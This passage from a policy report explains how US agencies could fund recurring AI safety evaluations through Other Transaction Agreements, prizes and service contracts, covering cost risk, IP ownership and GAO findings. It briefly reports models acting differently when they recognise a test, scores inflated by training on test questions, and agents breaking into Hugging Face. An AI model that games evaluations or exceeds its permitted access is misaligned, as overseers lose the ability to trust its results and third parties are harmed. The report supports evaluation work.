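# Paying for recurring AI safety evaluation: Other Transaction Agreements, prizes and service contracts

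## What is being bought, and who pays for it now?

AI safety evaluation is the testing of AI models to judge what harm they could do, through misuse or through behaviour nobody asked for. Testers try to find out, for example, whether a model can break into computer networks or help an amateur make a biological weapon, and whether it behaves differently when the situation looks like a test. Developers do much of this testing themselves. Government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms also test models from outside, and they need to be paid repeatedly because they have to answer the same questions about every new model.

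A US agency can buy recurring AI safety evaluations in several ways. Under an Other Transaction Agreement (OTA), the agency and the seller negotiate terms largely free of the standard procurement rules. In a prize competition, entrants do the work at their own expense, and the agency pays only those who meet the criteria or score best on them. A standing service contract sets the terms once, and the agency then orders individual jobs under it as needed. These options divide risk and ownership differently, and how well each division works depends on what the seller has to deliver.

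### A measurement, a list of failures, an opinion

People in the field use "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "audit" loosely, sometimes for the same job. The differences matter in a contract because the buyer receives something different from each.

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or will do, and its product is a measurement. A report might state that a model completed 14 of 40 hacking tasks with a given set of tools and number of attempts (the numbers are made up). The product includes those conditions as well as the score, because a second tester needs them to repeat the work. The labour needed to produce a score varies a lot. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks without a person prompting each step), gave the example of an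 agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. To learn whether it made a serious mistake on the way, someone has to go through every step it took, which costs more than checking the booking.

The buyer also has to decide who chooses the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the independent work the company arranges as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included offensive cybersecurity, deception, and whether the model could plan workable laboratory experiments. A contract for open-ended work can specify the question and the date of the report, but the amount of testing needed is much harder to specify in advance.

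Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. It produces a list of failures, preferably with the steps to reproduce each one. If the list is short, the buyer cannot tell from the list alone whether the system is sturdy or the testers were weak or ran out of time.

An audit is an independent check of a developer's system or safety practices against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported opinion. An auditor may run no tests and instead examine the developer's own tests, records and decisions. The closest current examples are probably the reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports by METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mentions several from the past year in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The standard is mostly missing. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic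 is funding its own independent evaluator* that no standards yet exist for what "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with close to staff-level access, may see or must report. Without a standard, two honest auditors can reach different opinions of the same company, and the buyer has no basis for saying that either did the job badly.

Public policy has so far blurred the distinction. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document, on 29 September 2026. According to the summary in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, each company should have "independent audits or evaluations". A company could satisfy that wording with a measurement of one capability or an opinion on its whole safety programme, at very different prices.

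### Why the work comes back

Testing recurs because companies release new models, and because a single model can need testing at several stages of its development. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the team that later became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested early versions of it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats the caution attached to that work: ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own additional training on it, before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities at launch. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development) and the candidates for launch.

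Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the last version of a model is not enough either. It says that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished product could not have caught it. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator and stands to gain if buyers accept the argument. Its point about timing still holds, but acting on it is expensive because buyers must pay for work throughout the year instead of a test at each launch.

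Changed safeguards are another reason to repeat an evaluation. Developers use training and filters to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testing with these safeguards off shows what the model can do, and testing with them on shows what a member of the public could get from it. If the developer later rewrites a filter, the first finding still stands, but someone has to repeat the second test even though the underlying model is the same.

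Tests also become less useful once a developer knows the questions, because a model can then be trained to answer them, either deliberately or because the questions ended up in the training text. Its score rises without a matching rise in ability. The usual remedy is a held-out test, which the tester keeps secret from the developer. But secrecy is hard to maintain over many rounds, and Apollo also lists the problem of "evaluation awareness", in which models behave differently when they can recognise a test. A buyer who signs for three years of evaluations is therefore paying for new tests as well as the labour of running them.

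### Paying the developer and paying the tester

News reports about "testing agreements" often run together two purchases with little in common.

A buyer can pay a developer for access to an unreleased model, for engineers to prepare a version without safeguards and answer the testers' questions, or for fixing what the testers find. Only the developer can sell these things, so no rival bid holds the price down. The buyer also risks paying for repairs that the developer would have made anyway, since the developer has its own reasons for not releasing a faulty product.

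A buyer can also pay an outsider to test. Several organisations can do this work, at least in principle, and the buyer can compare their prices and track records. It is hard to keep the tester independent, especially when the buyer is the developer of the model being tested. The tester also needs access that only the developer can give, so a government can hire excellent testers and still get nothing if the developer refuses access.

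### What a contract has to settle

An example with invented figures makes the contract terms easier to follow. Suppose a buyer wants an outside supplier to evaluate models from five developers, four times a year per developer for three years, or 60 evaluations in total. If each evaluation costs the supplier about $400,000 for staff, computing and writing new tests, the programme costs $24 million, or $8 million a year.

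Under a fixed price, the supplier keeps whatever is left after its costs and absorbs any loss. If it charges $440,000 per evaluation, or $26.4 million in total, its expected margin is $2.4 million. But suppose the third year's models are agents that work for days at a time, which raises the cost of each of the last 20 evaluations to $520,000. The supplier would then spend $16 million in the first two years and $10.4 million in the third, for a total of $26.4 million, leaving no margin.

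Under reimbursed cost, the buyer pays whatever the work reasonably costs plus a fee. With a fee of $40,000 per evaluation, the same run of events costs the buyer $28.8 million, and the supplier still earns its $2.4 million. The buyer takes on the risk that models become harder to test, but it also removes the supplier's incentive to limit losses under a fixed price by doing less testing. A supplier losing money at a fixed price can run each task fewer times or read fewer of the agent's steps, and the buyer can seldom tell because the report will look much the same.

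What triggers payment is a separate choice. Payment for effort is a set rate per day or month of work. A milestone payment is a fixed sum for finishing a defined step, whatever the supplier spent on it, such as $100,000 when the test plan is ready and $300,000 when the buyer has the report. In an outcome-scored contract, some or all of the money depends on a measured result, such as the number of flaws a red team finds or the score a developer's model reaches. This gives someone a financial interest in what the report contains, whereas a milestone payment for the report depends only on its delivery.

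The parties also have to agree who owns the intellectual property (IP). Background IP is what a party brings to the work, such as an evaluator's existing test suite or the developer's model. Foreground IP is what the work creates, including new tasks, records of the model's behaviour and the findings. Ownership matters more for recurring evaluations than for a single job. If the supplier owns the tests written in the first year, the buyer cannot change suppliers in the second without paying to redo much of the work. If the buyer owns the tests, publishing them will gradually make them less useful for later evaluations.

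### What the US government gets, and what it pays

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the CAISI name in June 2025. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

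The institute's dealings with developers date from August 2024, when it signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for it to get access to major new models before and after public release. In return, the institute planned to give each company feedback on possible safety improvements.

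On 5 May 2026 the center added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reported that the center had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the new agreements brought all five major US developers, by its count, into voluntary testing with a center that still lacked permanent legal standing.

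Neither announcement mentions payment in either direction, though the agreements themselves could include a clause on costs. NIST describes an exchange in kind. The developer gives access to its model and presumably bears the cost of preparing it, while the government tests the model with its own staff and shares what it learns with the developer. On the public evidence, these agreements are not purchases from developers. The Pentagon does pay frontier developers, but under a different type of agreement.

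The testing still costs taxpayers money, though not much. The center's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported. The invented programme of 60 evaluations would use four-fifths of that allocation. If the center had received $10 million a year for the 20 months from August 2024 to May 2026 and spent it all on the 40 evaluations, each would have cost about $420,000. That is a rough upper limit, and the true average was presumably a good deal lower, since the center also does research and works on standards.

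CIO Dive reported that NIST later removed the May announcement from its website without explanation. (CIO Dive dates the announcement to 6 May, but the release is dated 5 May.) MeriTalk covered the agreements independently. The removal does not show that the agreements lapsed. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* still described the center as having a role in the government's pre-deployment testing of frontier models.

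NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced that the center had also signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for computing across organisations that do not share their data. The aim is to run evaluations in which the data, the model or the test stays confidential. If the method works, a tester could keep its held-out test from the developer while the developer kept its model from the tester, which would make negotiations over IP less contentious. However, a CRADA is poorly suited to buying a service, because under 15 U.S.C. 3710a a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities to the joint work but may not give its partner funds.

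A second federal route opened on 2 June 2026, when the White House issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it. The same agencies had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Confidentiality, security and IP terms protect the developer during that time, and nothing in the order may be read as creating a mandatory licence. An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days, according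 to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order provides almost no money. It doesn't pay developers for access or set a budget for outside evaluators. One provision directs budget officials to look for existing grant funds that could go to work on detecting software vulnerabilities, and everything in the order is subject to the availability of appropriations. The order also calls for testing of cyber capabilities only, whereas the center has also tested for biological and chemical risks.

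How the framework handles costs in practice is not public. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Five weeks later the text was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

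The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges who has crossed it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes hiring federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, and they already have Defense Department contracts, cleared staff and secure buildings. The proposal concedes that an extra assessor would require time and resources. The existing contracts make the idea practical, but they also mean that the Defense Department would be paying the assessor while running the agency being checked.

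Events since October have made the center look like a less steady buyer. The Associated Press found that its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center also has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Some observers told the AP that moving closer to the president could bring more funding, but so far that is only a hope.

### Who pays the outside evaluators

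Official documents increasingly assume that independent evaluators exist and that someone funds them. The September accord is one example. Another is the set of voluntary incident-handling practices that NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency issued on 16 October 2026. Its recommended preparations include independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). Neither provides funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

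Donors provide most of METR's funding. Those it names include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also buys testing work for itself. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR has taken no funding from AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and METR's *Why donate?* extends the rule against AI company funding to gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers.

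That policy makes it harder for METR to match the wages developers pay. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's Elizabeth Barnes explained that METR has to compete with developers for staff, because the people who can judge developers' safety arguments might otherwise work for them. The policy also leaves out support in kind. Developers give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for by the amount of text processed. An evaluator can hardly work without access to the models, and the tokens are not a fee for a favourable report, but they are worth money and a developer can stop supplying them.

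Anthropic has chosen to pay an evaluator directly. In September 2026 it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, to red-team its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc reported that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, or at least 20 times the federal center's allocation, but it is a forecast of investment by two business partners and does not translate into a price per test.

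Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better and that it was paying because neither existed yet. It might be uneasy about paying because, under its own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to the October update and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluations, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture may well be large enough to lose one client without much harm, so its financial dependence is arguable. It is harder to argue that Accenture is operationally independent, because it has built so much of its own work on Claude Code.

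Six METR staff now work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an internal risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. With evaluators that are new to it, Anthropic told Reuters in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides build a working relationship. Anthropic's stated reason for the difference is familiarity, but there are too few cases to rule out that unpaid evaluators get more freedom than paid ones.

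OpenAI followed on 16 November 2026 with agreements for a first phase of embedded assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, counts four assessors, including Apollo Research, the research company Goodfire and METR. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Published fees for the four are hard to find. If METR kept to its policy, at least one of the agreements involves no fee.

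## How does an Other Transaction Agreement divide cost and performance risk?

The Pentagon pays frontier AI developers through Other Transaction Agreements (OTAs). An OTA is a binding contract, but it falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard rules for federal procurement contracts. It also differs from a grant and from a cooperative research agreement like the one between CAISI and OpenMined.

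A FAR contract comes with standard clauses on matters such as cancellation, cost records and disputes. An OTA has no such defaults. The parties start with a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The law therefore doesn't determine who pays when the work fails or costs more than planned. Depending on what the parties negotiate, either the supplier or the government can bear every overrun.

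### Which rules fall away and which stay

According to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), the FAR, the Pentagon's supplement to it and the Competition in Contracting Act do not apply to OTAs. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply either. If an agency rejects an evaluation report that the supplier considers finished, there is no statutory procedure for resolving the disagreement, so the parties need to have written their own into the agreement. Similarly, if a developer releases a new type of model halfway through the work, the agency can order different tests without the supplier's consent only if the agreement gives it that right. The agreement should also specify whether the supplier gets more money for such changes.

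*Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (10 U.S.C. 4022) still requires officials to use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable" and to follow federal procurement ethics rules. An agreement that pays more than $5 million must normally let the head of GAO examine all participants' records for up to three years after the final payment. That requirement does not cover a party that had no other agreement giving the government audit access in the previous year, so a young evaluation firm could be exempt. Security rules for classified and sensitive information also still apply, as do Congress's limits on how an agency may spend its money.

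By law, the government does not have to release a bidder's proposal or its properly marked technical information under the Freedom of Information Act for five years. This gives a firm that describes a held-out test in its bid some assurance that a developer cannot get the description by filing a request.

### Research, prototype and production agreements

NASA used the first other transactions after Congress created the agency in 1958. The Pentagon's authority dates from 1989, when Congress temporarily allowed DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to use OTAs for research. Congress added prototypes in 1993, extended the authority to the military services in 1996 and made the prototype authority permanent in 2015.

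There are now three kinds of OTA. A research OTA pays for basic, applied or advanced research, and the government is supposed to contribute no more than the other parties where practicable. A prototype OTA pays for developing or trying out something for defence use. A production OTA can only follow a prototype OTA that the agency awarded competitively and the supplier completed successfully.

The statutory definition of a prototype includes a proof of concept, a process, and a new application of commercial technology for defence purposes. A first trial of a method for red-teaming a military planning assistant would easily fit this definition. But the project must also be directly relevant to the effectiveness of the department's personnel or to improving systems that the department or the armed forces use or plan to acquire. A general study of what the public could do with a commercial chatbot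 is harder to fit within that requirement, although it may matter more for public safety.

Only Defense Department officials can use section 4022, so CAISI, which belongs to a civilian department, cannot. Some civilian agencies have similar powers, but Morrison Foerster's *DoD Issues Updated Other Transactions (OT) Guide* (2023) cautions that only certain agencies may use OTAs.

### From a problem to a signed agreement

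The agency starts by describing a problem and generally doesn't prescribe a solution. The Department of Defense gives the Global Hawk drone as an example. In 1994 DARPA issued a two-page description of an aircraft that could reach 60,000 feet and stay up for 24 hours, at no more than $10 million each, and left the design to industry. An agency buying an evaluation could similarly ask whether a model reveals restricted documents when manipulated, and let bidders propose how to test this.

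One common way to choose a supplier is a commercial solutions opening, which has three phases:

1. Companies send a short outline, typically five pages or 15 slides.
2. The agency invites the most promising companies to present their ideas, with a rough price, a schedule and their position on data rights.
3. The companies that remain submit full proposals, and the agency negotiates with them.

During negotiation, officials and the supplier can write the statement of work together. GAO notes that they can exchange draft language and revise it on the spot, while a competitive FAR purchase generally restricts direct communication during the solicitation. This probably helps a great deal with AI evaluations, because the supplier often knows better than the agency which tests are feasible.

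The supplier also knows better than the government what evaluations cost. The Department of Defense tells its officers to try every other source of price evidence, including commercial prices, before asking a supplier for cost information, because these requests deter new firms. That advice is sensible for software with many customers, but frontier evaluations have few published prices, so an officer who follows it may have little to judge a bid by.

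The parties then choose the payment terms. They can fix milestones in advance, make a milestone conditional on an earlier result, or make it an option that binds nobody until the agency exercises and funds it. The government may also pay in advance, which helps a small firm that must buy computing time before it can deliver anything.

The supplier invoices as it reaches each milestone or, under a cost-based agreement, as it spends money. The agency can withhold an appropriate amount if the supplier does not deliver a report included in the price. If the supplier misses a technical milestone, the agency should decide whether to change the project or stop it.

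### Who can get a prototype OTA

An agency may sign a prototype OTA only if the project meets one of four conditions in the U.S. Code:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
- All the significant participants, apart from the government, are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least one third of the total cost.
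- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement, because it allows an arrangement that would not work under an ordinary contract or would bring in new defence suppliers.

A company can work only for the Pentagon and still be "nontraditional." It qualifies if, for at least a year before the solicitation, it has performed no Pentagon contract or subcontract that was subject to full coverage under the federal cost accounting standards. These standards prescribe how a contractor records its costs and allocates them among jobs. According to the department's 2023 guide, full coverage begins at $50 million in covered awards, which exclude commercial contracts, contracts with small businesses and many competitively priced fixed-price contracts.

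A frontier AI laboratory that sells mainly to commercial customers should easily qualify as a nontraditional contractor and should not have to pay a share of the cost. Large companies can qualify too. GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional even though the Pentagon committed $1.7 billion to it through OTAs in four years.

A small evaluation firm would normally qualify both as a small business and as a nontraditional contractor. If a traditional defence contractor wins the agreement and gives the firm a significant part in it, nobody has to contribute the one-third share. The law sets no minimum percentage for "significant". The agreements officer, who signs for the government, decides whether the firm's part is significant, based for example on whether it supplies a key technology or does much of the work. An evaluator that receives little of the budget could still qualify if the project depends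 on its test method.

The first condition explicitly includes nonprofit research institutes, so one can qualify even if large existing defence contracts prevent it from counting as nontraditional. METR refuses money from AI companies, but that would not be an obstacle because it already accepts government funding.

The cost share would matter most to a traditional contractor working alone. For the invented programme of 60 evaluations costing $24 million, non-federal sources would have to provide at least one third, or $8 million. The Department of Defense allows contributions of labour, equipment or intellectual property as well as cash, and they can come from a third party. A developer could therefore supply part of the share, perhaps in computing, for a test of its own model, which could compromise the evaluation's independence. The four conditions don't rule this out, so the agency would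 have to forbid it in the agreement.

### Who has to approve it

The statute requires no special finding for a prototype OTA expected to cost the department $100 million or less, counting all options. Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting activity (the senior official in charge of a buying office) must determine in writing that the project meets one of the four conditions and that using an OTA is essential to its success. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive must find that using an OTA is essential to critical national security objectives, and the department must give Congress's defence committees 30 days' notice. At DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency, the director makes both determinations.

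Congress moved these approvals to lower-ranking officials in December 2024, so the levels in the 2023 guide are out of date. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, updated on 23 September 2026, lists only a spelling correction to the law since then. The Department of Defense's *Authority for Use of Other Transactions for Prototype Projects* (2025) sets stricter levels for combatant commands and for defence agencies the statute does not name. They need the senior procurement executive's approval above $100 million and an under secretary's above $500 million.

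The same memorandum measures each transaction separately, even when several belong to one project. An agency that splits a large testing programme among five evaluators could therefore stay below a threshold that a single agreement would cross. Few evaluation programmes will come close to a threshold. The 60 evaluations in the earlier example, priced at $26.4 million in total, would need no special determination.

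### Who pays for an overrun

Suppose a supplier charges a fixed $450,000 per evaluation and expects each to cost $400,000, leaving a margin of $50,000. (The figures are again invented.) If one evaluation costs $700,000, perhaps because the testers need weeks of extra work to get the model to use its tools properly, the supplier loses $250,000 on it. That loss equals the margin on five evaluations that cost what the supplier expected, so it makes no profit across the six.

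The table compares these six evaluations, with a total cost of $2.7 million, under three sets of terms.

| Terms | Government pays | Supplier gains or loses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed milestones totalling $450,000 per evaluation | $2.7 million | $0 |
| Reimbursed cost plus a $50,000 fee per evaluation | $3.0 million | +$300,000 |
| Supplier pays one third of actual cost, with no fee | $1.8 million | −$900,000 |

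Fixed milestones put the whole $300,000 overrun on the supplier, but the government may still pay for that risk through a higher price. If the supplier knows that one evaluation in six will overrun by this much, its average cost is $450,000, and it has to charge $500,000 to earn the margin it wanted. A small firm is also more exposed to bad luck. If it does ten evaluations at the original price and two overrun, it loses $100,000 overall and may have no other business to cover the loss.

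If an agreement reimburses the supplier's costs, the government pays for any overrun and needs to see the supplier's books. The Department of Defense advises against such agreements with suppliers whose accounting systems cannot comply with generally accepted accounting principles, and it strongly discourages terms that would make a supplier change its system. Ordinary business accounts may be enough, but the supplier still has to track project spending and accept some form of audit.

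Cost sharing looks cheapest for the government because the supplier pays $900,000. A developer might accept that for work that also improves a product it sells. A tester has less to gain, especially if it must keep the tests secret and cannot reuse them for other clients. The split of any overrun depends on the agreement's wording. In the table, the shares apply to actual cost, so the supplier pays $100,000 of the overrun. If the agreement instead caps the government's contribution at two thirds of the planned cost, or $1.6 million, the supplier pays the entire overrun, for a total of $1.1 million.

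To reduce the problem, the parties can agree on a small fixed price for a first look at the model, then price the main tests once the supplier knows what they involve. They could also fix a price for an estimated amount of effort, such as 1,000 hours. That limits the supplier's loss, but the hours may run out before the testers have an answer, so the agency takes on more of the performance risk.

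Performance risk is harder to specify in an agreement for an evaluation than in one for a drone. A supplier can promise to attempt 40 tasks ten times each and hand over complete records, but not that the results will settle whether a model is dangerous. If the milestone requires only a report, the agency may pay for thin work. If the report must satisfy the agency, the supplier risks losing payment over findings the agency dislikes. A milestone based on the number of completed runs, with records to prove it, is safer for both. The agency needs those records because the Department of Defense recommends that fixed-amount agreements generally not include audit provisions.

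Another risk is late delivery by the developer, which neither party controls. If the model arrives six weeks late, the supplier may have staff waiting with nothing to test. The agreement has to specify whether deadlines move and who pays for the idle time.

### When one side wants to stop

The government can normally terminate a FAR contract unilaterally, but the contractor generally can't. Officials told GAO that some OTAs allow either side to withdraw. This protects a supplier from having to continue a loss-making programme, but it weakens the protection that fixed milestones give the agency. A supplier with this right may leave after two bad overruns, and the agency would then have to find another evaluator mid-programme.

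The payment due on termination is also negotiable. Suppose the supplier has received $100,000 for a test plan and is working towards a $350,000 payment for the report when the agency runs out of money. The supplier has spent $250,000. If unfinished milestones earn nothing, it keeps the $100,000 and loses $150,000. If the agency reimburses the supplier's costs, the supplier breaks even. If the agency pays by percentage of completion, measured by cost, the supplier has done 62.5 percent of the work and receives a total of $281,250. The Department of Defense tells officers to consider how much risk companies in the industry usually accept, but evaluators of frontier models have had little time to develop a standard practice.

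### What GAO found

GAO's September 2025 review is the most useful public account of how the Pentagon uses OTAs. GAO analysed federal procurement records for fiscal years 2021 to 2024 and compared them with the Pentagon's reports to Congress. It also interviewed officials and studied 18 weapon programmes, mostly to learn how prototypes moved into production. The programmes came from the Army and the Space Force, so they do not represent the whole department, and the review left out research OTAs.

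The Pentagon committed ("obligated") over $18 billion through prototype and production OTAs in fiscal 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. Over the four years the Government Accountability Office examined, prototype agreements accounted for $56.3 billion of $62.9 billion, or 90 percent.

Ten vendors received $35.9 billion, about 57 percent of all obligations. Four of them manage consortia, which are groups of companies, universities and nonprofits organised around a field of technology. The government pays a manager to recruit members, circulate its requests and pass most of the money on to the members that do the work. The four managers received about $24.5 billion, and the other six vendors received about $11.4 billion, or 18 percent of all obligations. Spending looks less concentrated when the managers are excluded, but the six can also receive money as consortium members, so their true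 share could be well above 18 percent.

About half of prototype spending went through consortia. Joining one could be easier for a small evaluator than finding each opportunity alone. In the four consortia GAO examined, nontraditional contractors made up 80 to 85 percent of members and led roughly 50 to 60 percent of projects. Membership doesn't guarantee work, and outsiders can't always see who got it because some records name the consortium's manager as the vendor doing the work. GAO found this in 395 of the 2,431 consortium records it checked for 2023 and 2024.

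Officials told GAO that they had less insight into costs under OTAs. FAR clauses can require a contractor to support its proposed prices with more data and make it easier to bring in the department's auditors. One official who had signed a production OTA thought the government would have got a better deal under a FAR contract. Insight into costs matters for recurring evaluations because if the agency never sees what the first year's tests cost, it negotiates the second year's price knowing little more than it did at the start.

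GAO's figures cannot show whether OTAs gave better value than FAR contracts would have, because they count commitments and GAO did not match similar projects bought in different ways. The figures also give little indication of how much money reached new firms. About 94 percent of obligations went to agreements that reported significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, but the Pentagon does not know what those contractors received. The Pentagon's count of resulting production contracts was also unreliable. Its 2023 report listed 48 FAR production contracts that had followed from prototype OTAs, but GAO found that only seven were FAR production contracts. The published totals also do not separate AI evaluations from other purchases, such as vaccines, satellites and rifle sights.

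### Speed and new suppliers against weaker protections

The best evidence for OTAs comes from the officials who use them. One told GAO that bids usually arrived one to two months after an OTA solicitation, versus three to six months for a FAR contract. Another team reviewed proposals orally and estimated that it saved more than three months. A saving of that size could let testers see an AI model before its release rather than after. But total award times in GAO's sample ranged from about one to 16 months, and the Department of Defense treats the claim that OTAs are always faster as a myth. OTAs can take longer because every term is open to negotiation.

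Access to new firms is a stronger reason to use an OTA for this work. Many of the organisations that can test frontier models have never built accounting systems for federal contracts, and requiring such a system before a first trial would make little sense. Officials also said that nontraditional firms gave them specialised knowledge they could not otherwise have obtained. But in most of the programmes GAO studied, those firms were subcontractors to traditional defence companies, so an OTA does not ensure that the specialist deals directly with the government.

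The agreements officer has to use judgment to supply the protections an OTA leaves out. This is a serious weakness when officers are scarce. One Pentagon component told GAO that it had turned down requests for production OTAs because it lacked experienced staff.

The administration has nevertheless pushed for wider use of OTAs. A memorandum of 6 March 2025 made them the default award for programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, according to *DoW Other Transactions* by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) An executive order of 9 April 2025 set out a general preference for OTAs in defence purchases. In November 2025 Secretary Hegseth announced that the department would soon mandate OTAs and other non-FAR methods whenever feasible, according to JD Supra's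 *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5*.

A mandate to use OTAs could undermine the flexibility it is meant to spread. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) favors wider use of OTAs but argues that any direction beyond the statutes should be guidance, not rules. That argument also applies to rules requiring OTAs. An officer who must use an OTA cannot choose a FAR contract, even when the supplier's costs are uncertain and the agency needs to see them.

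Congress may be reducing the need for OTAs. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 eases several compliance requirements for nontraditional contractors, according to GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*. If a small evaluator can take an ordinary contract without overhauling its accounting system, the agency can hire it that way and keep the standard protections on termination and disputes.

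## Can an Other Transaction Agreement pay for the same work year after year?

A prototype project ends once the supplier has shown whether something works, but an agency needs new evaluations for as long as developers release new models. An agency that starts with a prototype OTA therefore needs a lawful way to keep paying afterwards. It can give the same supplier a follow-on production award without a new competition, sign a series of separate prototype agreements, or move to a standard contract. Since December 2025, the Pentagon may also be able to buy evaluations as a commercial service, without treating them as prototypes.

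### When an evaluation is a prototype

Congress added the current definition of a prototype project to the U.S. Code in December 2022. It covers proofs of concept, processes, new applications of commercial technology, pilots, agile development and demonstrations of operational usefulness. The list follows the word "includes", so other kinds of project may also qualify. "Model" is listed too, between "proof of concept" and "process", so it presumably means a preliminary version of something, and testing an AI model does not become a prototype project just because the software is called a model.

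The invented programme evaluates models from each of five developers in 12 quarterly rounds, for a total of 60 evaluations. The work before the first round fits the definition most easily. If nobody has a reliable test for whether a military planning assistant can be manipulated into revealing restricted documents, writing one and checking that it gives consistent results is both a proof of concept and the development of a process.

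The first run should qualify too, as a pilot or a demonstration. GAO interpreted these terms generously for similar work in *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), its decision on a protest by the software company Oracle. The Army had hired REAN Cloud to move military applications to a commercial cloud service, and Oracle argued that this was ordinary commercial work. GAO found that the Army could fairly call it a pilot, a test or a demonstration. Neither side could name any part of the Defense Department that had already done something similar. GAO relied on the department's guidance because the law did not yet define a prototype, but the current definition uses much of the same language. An evaluation method that is already common among AI developers could therefore still be a prototype when the department first tries it.

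By the twelfth run, the agency knows that the method works and wants only the result. A lawyer could argue that each round is a new prototype project because it tests a new AI model whose value to the department nobody has demonstrated. The argument is plausible if the agency is deciding whether to adopt that model, because the department is then trying out the model itself. It is much weaker if the agency only wants an up-to-date measurement of a product it already uses. A major change in method, such as redesigning the tests for agents that work for days at a time, could also justify a new prototype project. Replacing the questions in a held-out test probably would not, since that is routine upkeep.

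### What follow-on production allows

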